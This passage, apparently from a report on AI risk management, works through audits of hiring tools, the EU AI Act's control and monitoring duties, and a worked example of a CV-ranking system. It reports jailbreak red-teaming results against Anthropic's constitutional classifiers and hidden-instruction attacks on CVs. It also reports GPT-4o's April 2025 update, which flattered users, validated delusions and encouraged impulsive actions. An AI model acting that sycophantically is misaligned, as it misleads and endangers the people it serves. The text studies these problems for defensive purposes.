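For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, they checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Eighteen employers had published an audit report and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

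These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one of them need an audit, and outsiders cannot see how much weight each gives the software's output. An employer with no public report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be keeping its report private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

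Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. An audit with a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws, and the employer's lawyers may see that as a more serious risk than a fine for not publishing. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Unpublished audits may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

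Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This does not contradict the earlier finding, because a single audit contains many ratios and needs only one low ratio to count. The larger collection also showed how little some audits could establish:

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share of audits |
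|---|---|
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No date of first use that the researchers could identify | 86% |
| No job or position that the researchers could identify | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition should rule out | 54% |

Missing data can greatly change the result. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women, another 50 people applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. With the men's rate at 50%, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed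 that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

An audit might contain little or no information about the employer that published it, because the city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If real data are too scarce, auditors can use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. The researchers could find a 2024 renewal for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the renewals appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier reports.

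### What the Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

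By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the department's priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement could deal with missing and defective audits, but it would not set a minimum impact ratio or require an employer to repair a tool after a bad result.

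Not all of these problems come from relying on evaluations, since vague scope and weak inspection would also undermine a law that required full programmes. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old reports, all of which a city could adopt without requiring a programme. But Local Law 144 does not require a named person at the employer to decide whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable, find out what caused it or stop using the tool, so an employer can publish the figure and continue as before.

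### Why programmes need evaluations

Outsiders could find the flaws in New York's audits because the audits contained numbers. Researchers could recalculate the ratios, and the Comptroller could give the same 32 documents to different reviewers and compare the answers. If employers had published only a description of their risk policy, an outsider could have judged little more than whether it looked thorough. Similarly, the Michigan researchers used the model's scores and patients' records, not Epic's internal documents, to discover that Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

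Testing systems under the same conditions also lets buyers compare products and lets providers see whether a fix worked. A written description of two providers' procedures would not show which provider's system treats people with career gaps better. Outside testers' findings can also lead to improvements, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* reports that this has happened in the institute's work with AI companies.

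Without such measurements, risk management consists largely of paperwork. The provider of the CV system could record career gaps as a "medium" risk and review the entry every quarter without learning that 120 extra people a year lose their chance of an interview.

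## Choosing controls and using technical safety tools

A test can reveal 120 extra wrongful rejections a year, but it doesn't prevent them, so the provider of the CV system has to choose controls. It could retrain the model, print a warning, ask employers to have people read more CVs, or combine these. Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act narrows the choice by setting an order of preference.

### Design first, then protection, then information

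Under the wording on the European Commission's page, the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". For risks it cannot eliminate, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers the information that Article 13 requires and, where appropriate, training.

For the CV system, removing employment dates from the data the model reads is a design change. Having a recruiter recheck low-ranked CVs that show a career gap is a protective measure. Telling employers the error rate for people with gaps, and training recruiters to expect these errors, comes last.

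The order matters because the later measures depend more on other people. A design change reaches every employer that installs the new version, and it works just as well when recruiters are in a hurry. A second look works only while somebody does it properly, and a warning works only if the right person reads it and has time to act. Warnings also require the least work from the provider, since they leave most of it to the customer, so without a fixed order many providers would probably start with warnings.

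An experiment by European Commission researchers supports putting design first, because correcting the AI helped more than relying on people to notice its bias. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. They followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, although the professionals' own biases still had an influence.

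The steps are cumulative, so a provider that removes most of a risk by design still has to deal with the rest. The iTeh Standards sample of the draft standard prEN 18228 lists a clause on the hierarchy of risk control, which may settle some of the arguments over the article's wording.

The *Risk management guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes two further responses to risk. An organisation can avoid a risk by not starting the activity or by ending it, which removes the risk more completely than any redesign. It can also transfer a risk, for instance by buying insurance, but AESIA notes that this is a way of managing the organisation's own risks. An insurance payment to an employer would not get a rejected applicant an interview.

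### Where the technical tools fit

Article 9(5) does not list particular tools, and some could fit in more than one place.

| Tool | How it works | Usual place in the order | Possible use in the CV system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and feature changes | The provider changes the training data or the details that the model reads | Design | Remove employment dates |
| Safety training | Further training teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour | Design | Teach a language model to ignore instructions hidden in a CV |
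| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks or flags certain content | Protection | Remove invisible text before scoring |
| Abstention | The system gives no answer when it is too uncertain | Protection | Pass a badly scanned CV to a recruiter without a score |
| Access limits | The organisation restricts who can use the system and what it can reach | Design or protection | Prevent the software from sending rejection letters |
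| Logging | The system records events automatically | Protection, indirectly | Record which CVs recruiters open |
| Stop function | A person can halt the system | Protection | Return to an unranked list |

The amended Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime, because later monitoring depends on those records. The records prevent harm only if somebody reads them. The Act also requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". For the CV system, the safe state could be an unranked pile of CVs, which recruiters would take longer to sort through. Suddenly stopping an insulin pump could injure the patient, so engineers also have to design what happens after someone presses the button.

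Changing the data is the most direct treatment for a learned bias, but hiding personal details may achieve less than it seems to. In September 2021, Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender and age, and removed names and photos from the search results that recruiters see. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that the portal's software still recommended too few women between 2023 and 2025. They suggest that the software may have learned this from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. The study has no comparison from before 2021, so it can't show whether hiding these details helped.

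*BiasLab* (2026) tested how language models respond to contested workplace questions and found that, on employment gaps, they consistently favoured one side instead of giving a neutral account of the evidence. In a CV system built on such a model, a phrase such as "returning to work" could be enough to affect an applicant's score.

### What tools achieve and what they cost

Chatbot filters are among the controls measured in the most detail. Anthropic, a frontier developer, uses programs called constitutional classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation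 needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor that needs less compute. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals while it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The two scores together then determine whether the system refuses. In a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had passed on. The probe could therefore be oversensitive without blocking many users.

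At that rate, the filter would refuse 500 requests in every million. Those include justified refusals, so false alarms made up at most that share of all requests. In about 1,736 hours of testing, people paid to break the system made some 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. None found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

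The probe also performed well on its own. Cunningham and colleagues set it to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. When the probe used signals from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. So even when the average rate of false alarms is low, the rate can be much higher for chemists and biologists, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous substances.

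Abstention creates a different problem, because somebody has to handle the cases the system leaves undecided. Kaya and Bogers wrote a program that used first names to infer the gender of job seekers who had not stated it. It gave no answer for the 5.5% whose names were unfamiliar or missing. On the rest it scored 99.25 out of 100 on the F1 measure, which combines missed and mistaken labels. The program was a research aid, not a safety tool, but it shows the trade-off. If the CV system abstained equally often, recruiters would have to read 2,750 of the 50,000 CVs without a score.

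If unusual layouts or foreign diplomas caused most of the abstentions, those 2,750 people would not be a random selection, and their chances would depend on how carefully recruiters read the unscored applications. Abstention also doesn't catch confident mistakes. A model that has learned to mark down applicants for career gaps may do so without any sign of uncertainty.

### Checking that a control works

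An example in AESIA's guideline shows why controls need testing. A company uses AI to help decide promotions, and the guideline rates the risk of a leak of employees' data at 3 for probability and 4 for impact, for a score of 12. The company then adds access controls, and the guideline assumes that the score falls to 4, the limit set in advance, so the company can accept the risk. That assumption is reasonable in a teaching example, but in a real risk file somebody could reach the limit just by entering a lower number.

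The draft standard prEN 18228 defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a specified requirement has been met. For a control, the evidence must show whether it is installed, whether it lowers the risk in the real setting and whether it creates a new risk.

If the provider removes employment dates, it should first check what the model receives in the version customers use, since an old connection to an employer's database might still supply the dates even if they are missing from the development copy. It should then repeat the error test on CVs it did not use to develop the change. It also needs results from recruiters working with the new ranking, because a fairer order helps little if the extra applicants are still just below the point where recruiters stop reading.

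New risks from a control are easier to overlook because the team is looking for the old one. For example, removing dates from CVs could make the ranking wrongly reject more applicants who have no employment gap. A filter that deletes all white text to remove hidden instructions would also delete genuine qualifications from CVs that use white text on a dark sidebar.

Running a control in the background, as Anthropic did with its filter, can reveal such problems before they affect anyone. The provider applies the control to real data, records what it would have done and reviews a sample. This works well for filters but is less useful for a change to the recruiters' screen, because the recruiters would not see the change and the provider could not observe how they react to it.

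### Human oversight as a control

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse a result, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Providers build some oversight measures into the product, and deployers carry out others.

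In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric. For the CV system, the provider designs the screen and writes the warning about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many CVs a recruiter must review in a day. Awareness is also a modest aim, since people can know about a bias and still act on it.

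*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much biased AI advice affects people's choice of job candidates. Its 528 participants worked with simulated AI recommendations for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the candidates the AI recommended about 90% of the time, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* in the trade publication HCAMag.

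The equal rates without AI indicate that the advice produced the bias. HCAMag also cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. If their reviewers behave like these participants, that review gives applicants little protection against a badly biased system.

The Jobindex study had more favourable results. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies for which the portal's recruiters had seen a list of recommended candidates. They calculated the ratio of women's chance of selection to men's among all the CVs available online, so 1 means equal chances. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 for the AI's top recommendations, 0.79 for the candidates recruiters chose from the list, and 0.85 after they added people found through their own searches. When recruiters ignored the AI, the ratio was 0.81.

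Recruiters decided when to use the recommendations, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may partly reflect different kinds of jobs. The rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is stronger evidence that review helps, because both figures cover the same vacancies. Neither comparison shows whether the recruiters picked better-qualified people, and a ratio of 1 is not necessarily right for every job. Kaya also works for Jobindex.

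The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made some of their advice severely biased, whereas the Danish recruiters used an ordinary product, were responsible for the final list and could search for other candidates. Time may also matter. At Jobindex, the ratio was higher among candidates whose CVs the recruiters opened than among those they only saw in the results, and higher still among those they contacted. Recruiters have instructions to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain some of the changes from month to month.

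A better AI system can weaken human checks on its output. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when they had higher-quality AI. People may pay less attention to software that is usually right. An employer should therefore measure its recruiters' performance again after a major improvement to the model.

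AESIA's companion guide, *Human oversight guideline* (2025), suggests one way to do this. It recommends a "forced error mode", in which the system makes deliberate mistakes to test its users. The employer could place CVs from excellent but invented applicants near the bottom of the ranking and count how many the recruiters pick out. Because the applicants don't exist, nobody loses an interview if the recruiters miss them.

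European standards bodies are working on similar checks. The contents list for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight, includes clauses on testing for automation bias, overloaded reviewers and the time available to react. It also covers the independence of reviewers in remote biometric identification. For those systems, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Independence matters because a second reviewer adds little after seeing the first one's answer.

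### The CV system after two controls

The provider removes the career-gap feature, and in a new test the wrongful rejection rate for qualified applicants with a gap falls from 22% to 16%. That is still 6 points above the 10% rate for other qualified applicants, so the system fails the 3-point criterion. The employer therefore adds a human review. Separate software, whose output the ranking model cannot read, finds the low-ranked CVs with a gap and sends them to a recruiter. The recruiters reverse a quarter of the remaining wrongful rejections:

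1,000 × 0.16 = 160 wrongful rejections, and 160 × (1 − 0.25) = 120.

| | Wrongly rejected, of 1,000 qualified applicants with a gap | Rate | Difference from other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any control | 220 | 22% | 12 points, or 120 people a year |
| Without the career-gap feature | 160 | 16% | 6 points, or 60 people a year |
| With human review as well | 120 | 12% | 2 points, or 20 people a year |

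The final difference of 2 points meets the criterion. As the last row shows, the process still wrongly rejects 120 qualified applicants with a gap in total. Before the controls, it wrongly rejected 120 more of them than it would have at the rate for other applicants.

Neither control would have been enough alone. If the recruiters had reviewed the original ranking and reversed a quarter of its 220 wrongful rejections, 165 would have remained, a difference of 6.5 points. Staying within the limit now depends on the employer as well as the provider, because recruiters must reverse at least 30 of the 160 each year. Someone therefore has to check that their review does not weaken.

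To confirm the result, the provider again needs about 10,000 CVs from each group, because a test with 1,000 could not rule out a true difference above 3 points. The employer should also count how many unqualified applicants the second look moves up the list, because each one takes up interview time.

### Decisions that remain with people

The calculation assumes that recruiters give a second look only to CVs with a gap. If they gave every low-ranked CV the same second look and reversed a quarter of all wrongful rejections, the wrongful rejection rate for other qualified applicants would fall from 10% to 7.5%, while the rate for those with a gap would stay at 12%. Nobody would be worse off than under the narrower review and many would be better off, but the difference would grow to 4.5 points and exceed the limit. Software can calculate both results, but the provider and the employer have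 to decide, within the limits of equality law, whether they prefer a smaller difference or fewer wrongful rejections.

The same is true of a filter's sensitivity. Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more dangerous requests, but the filter will then refuse more harmless ones too. Measuring the filter cannot determine how many chemists with harmless questions it is fair to refuse in order to block one attack. Kaya and Bogers likewise use the American four-fifths rule only as an illustration, because what counts as acceptable depends on the context.

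Tools also address only the hazards that someone has chosen for them. A filter that blocked every question about weapons would not change the penalty for career gaps. The language models tested in *BiasLab* uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring, and *BiasLab* warns organisations against relying on a model's own assessment of whether to use AI in hiring.

AESIA holds people at the provider and at the organisation using an AI system ultimately responsible for what the system does. If one of the 120 applicants asks why she never got an interview, a log may show where the software ranked her and whether a recruiter opened her CV. Someone at the provider or the employer still has to explain why they accepted a process that wrongly rejects 12% of qualified people like her.

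## Monitoring after release, reporting incidents and reassessing changes

The CV system's final rate of 12% holds only while recruiters keep reversing a quarter of the ranking's wrongful rejections. Most of the low-ranked CVs they reread belong to people who don't qualify, so the work is dull, and after a few months the recruiters tire. They now reverse only 5% of the wrongful rejections. The ranking still places 160 qualified applicants with a gap too low each year, so the process ends with:

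160 × (1 − 0.05) = 152 wrongful rejections, a rate of 15.2%.

The extra wrongful rejections have risen from 20 to 52 a year. The difference from other qualified applicants is now 5.2 points, which is over the 3-point limit.

Retesting the model would show nothing new, because nobody has changed it. It would again wrongly reject 16% of qualified applicants with a gap on the provider's test CVs. A model's performance can drift as the data around it change, but in this case the recruiters' work changed, and the employer has to monitor that work to find out.

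### From a warning sign to a decision

After release, the organisation collects data, compares them with limits it set in advance, investigates when a figure crosses a limit, and corrects or withdraws the system. It then updates the risk file, which may change what it measures next, and repeats the process.

For the CV system, the employer could record how many low-ranked CVs recruiters open, how long they spend on each and how many they move up. It could also run a fixed set of old CVs through the software every week. If their scores change noticeably, the software has probably changed. If the scores stay the same while results for real applicants get worse, the employer should look first at the applicants and the recruiters for the cause.

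In the example, the old CVs get the same scores as before, and about as many people with career gaps apply as last year, but recruiters spend far less time rereading each CV than they did in the first month. The employer could limit how many CVs each person rereads in a day and rotate the task. It could also switch off the ranking and have recruiters read the CVs unranked until the review works again.

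A more lasting remedy is for the provider to retrain the model. If the ranking wrongly rejected 13% of qualified applicants with a gap instead of 16%, the system would meet the 3-point limit even if recruiters reversed nothing. Whichever remedy they choose, the old entry in the risk file is wrong, because it was based on the assumption that recruiters would always reverse 25%. The entry should now give the measured decline, the reading time that preceded it and the person who must respond next time.

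### How soon an alarm can sound

Reading time is only indirect evidence, so the employer also needs to measure directly how often recruiters reverse the ranking's mistakes. An auditor who takes no part in the second looks rereads the CVs that recruiters reviewed and identifies qualified people whom the ranking placed too low. After finding 60 such cases, the auditor counts how many the recruiters reversed and raises an alarm if the number is 8 or fewer.

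If the review works as planned, the expected number is 15. The chance of an alarm anyway is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0 to 8 reversals:

P(X ≤ 8) = Σ C(60, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁶⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.02, for k = 0 to 8.

The rule therefore gives a false alarm in about 2% of audits. If recruiters reverse only 5%, the expected number of reversals is 3, and the rule detects the problem more than 99% of the time.

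However, the ranking produces only about 13 wrongful rejections a month, so 60 cases take about four and a half months to arise. During that time, about 12 people lose a chance that a working review would have given them. The employer could audit fewer cases or set a more sensitive threshold, but both have a price:

| Rule | Time to collect cases | False alarms | Detects a fall to 5% | Detects a fall to 15% |
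|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases, alarm at 8 or fewer | 4½ months | 2% | Over 99% | 44% |
| 60 cases, alarm at 10 or fewer | 4½ months | 9% | Over 99% | 72% |
| 30 cases, alarm at 3 or fewer | 2¼ months | 4% | 94% | 32% |

The last column matters because a reversal rate of 15% already breaks the limit. It would leave 136 wrongful rejections, a difference of 3.6 points, and the original rule would miss it more than half the time. Raising the threshold to 10 seems worthwhile here. The employer would have to investigate each false alarm, and with audits every four and a half months there would be about one in four years.

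The auditor would also have to read about 1,200 CVs to find 60 wrongful rejections if nearly all of the 3,000 unqualified applicants with a gap rank low too. Planting invented CVs, as AESIA suggests, would give an answer within days, but recruiters may spot an invented star candidate more easily than a real applicant with a patchy record.

Counting reversals takes even less effort. In three months, a working review would correct the rankings of about ten wrongly ranked people, while a review by tired staff would correct about two. A low count is a reason to investigate, but it does not yet show that the review is failing, because fewer qualified people with gaps could have applied.

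A provider with ten customers of this size could pool their audits and collect 60 cases in about two weeks. That would quickly reveal a fault in the shared software. But tired recruiters at one employer would hardly affect the pooled results, so each employer still needs its own figures.

### What providers must do

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, they must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, so just receiving complaints would not be enough. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and the risk, and the provider must include a monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

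The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this plan by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendments replaced that requirement with one to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of hiring systems will then have three months before their duties begin.

Where relevant, monitoring must cover interaction with other AI systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates why with a hypothetical hospital. One AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's system on the ward uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm. The first vendor retrains its system on newer data, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now means something different, so the ward system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

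Article 20 requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act's rules, and to inform its customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, whereas a recall reaches customers who already have the software. If the CV system's ranking became unfair, withdrawal alone would not stop employers who already had the system from using it.

### What deployers must do

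Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the employer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

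If the instructions call for a careful second look, the tired recruiters are no longer following them, so the duty to suspend may not apply on a literal reading. The employer could still be in breach of Article 26, which also requires it to use the system as instructed and to give the people overseeing the system the necessary support.

Employers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. In the audit described above, by the time 60 cases have arisen, the employer may have only six weeks to investigate before the minimum period for the oldest logs ends. It should plan to keep the logs longer, within the limits of data protection law.

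### Serious incidents and their deadlines

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the AI system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The 2026 amendments left the outer deadlines unchanged:

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
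|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that waits a week before calling the provider may use up nearly half of it. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the distributor or importer and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty.

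A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could hide the cause, so it should save a copy of the version involved. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

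Deadlines counted in days are easier to apply to an event with a clear date, such as a patient's death, than to unfair ranking. The extra wrongful rejections in the CV example appear only as a pattern across months of decisions, and they are a serious incident only if they breach a law such as the EU's equality rules. The auditor might suspect a problem after 60 cases, the provider might confirm it a month later, and its lawyers might need longer to decide whether a 5.2-point difference is unlawful. The provider could argue that it became "aware" at any of these points.

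The Commission's draft guidance covers what counts as a serious incident, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. It also includes a reporting template and explains how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but it was still taking comments on the draft that November.

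The legislature postponed some provisions, though not Articles 72 and 73. But these two articles apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they start when the other high-risk duties do. Frontier developers report incidents under separate rules.

### When a changed system needs a new assessment

The conformity assessment covers a high-risk system as it was before any later corrections or updates, so Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

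Schnurr's main example is similar to the CV system. A retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification, because they add a new purpose, new kinds of data and a new function.

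Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the software to all its job openings, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. Each could alter who gets an interview, even the lower cut-off, which changes neither the code nor the training data. Schnurr leaves these cases open and asks the AI Office for criteria and worked examples.

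Whether a change counts as a substantial modification also determines who is responsible, because a deployer that makes one takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then give the deployer technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. An employer that changes a setting would probably not expect to take on the provider's duties.

A new assessment can build on the earlier one. Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr uses as a comparison, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. For the CV system, a new model would require new error tests, but not necessarily a new check of the stop function.

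Many small updates can add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch such changes, while keeping routine updates outside the regime so that companies are not discouraged from improving their systems. Schnurr's paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial change. The concern about discouraging improvements is still reasonable, because if every fix required a full assessment, a provider might not correct a system that it knows penalises people for career gaps.

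Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, asks when an updated system stops being the same system. In one example, a provider retrains a hospital's triage system overnight for about a month during a disease outbreak, and adds fairness rules and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. The system's accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

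Under Ferrario's test, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, its requirements for working properly and the degree to which it meets them. The triage system probably fails this test, unless the provider had planned for the changes. The test catches changes that an accuracy figure would miss. Applied strictly, the test would also count a system as new whenever it improved, so a regulator would need to allow performance to vary within some range before treating the system as new.

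The definition of a change matters even more for older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules will apply to most high-risk systems released before the duties begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A provider that sold the CV system to private employers in November 2027 would therefore have a reason to avoid redesigning it, even to make it fairer.

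### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to devices in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changing a device after release generally requires a further submission to the agency. A 2022 law allows the maker to include a predetermined change control plan in an earlier submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without another submission.

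FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan contain three parts:

- a description of each planned modification, specific enough for the maker to test it
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, evaluating it against limits set in advance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

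The device must stay within its intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The plans are optional.

In a worked example from FDA staff, an AI system highlights possible cancers in live images taken with the help of an imaging drug. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as the system's ability to find cancers, and to leave healthy tissue unmarked, stays above a set level. The maker retrains the model, which makes processing 20% faster while performance remains statistically equivalent. The maker has to document this change but doesn't need to make a new submission. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan did not cover that.

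Under EU law, similarly, changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications, and Article 43(4) confirms this for systems that keep learning after release. The provider of the CV system could plan to retrain the model each year on the same kind of data and release the new version only if it met the 3-point limit on 10,000 fresh CVs from each group. The plan would not cover using the system for promotions.

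The main difference is that FDA reviewers can reject a vague plan, whereas the provider of a hiring system assesses its own. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A provider that writes "regular model improvements" in its plan could later claim to have foreseen almost any change, so an employer should ask which changes the plan covers and what result would block an update.

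A research letter in *JAMA Health Forum* found that most makers of AI devices were not using change control plans, the American option (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve the devices.

### Models that a supplier can change

A plan works only if the provider controls the changes, but a supplier can replace a rented language model at any time. In Schnurr's example, the new model significantly affects the accuracy of the ranking. The replacement may be a substantial modification, depending partly on whether the provider foresaw such a change in its assessment.

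Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The contract could guarantee a fixed version of the model, advance notice of its replacement and a period when both versions are available. The provider could then run its error tests on the new version before switching, and return to the old one if the results were worse. Small companies may struggle to obtain such terms from a large supplier. The AI Office may publish template clauses, but they would be voluntary.

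Companies that supply AI systems also need information from those that use or modify them. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies someone else's system to inform the original provider. Suppliers that serve many customers online may be unable to monitor every use. A supplier could improve a model for most customers without knowing that one of them uses it to rank job applicants.

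### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, shows how quickly a company can correct a mistake when it controls the model. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. ChatGPT was a general consumer product, so the case did not test the EU's duties for high-risk systems.

OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users soon reported that the chatbot flattered them excessively and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call such behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

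OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial against the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions than to the experts' unease, and released the update.

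The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes this helped make it more agreeable. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial for the same reason that it was causing harm. Having more participants would not have fixed this. OpenAI also thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the problem.

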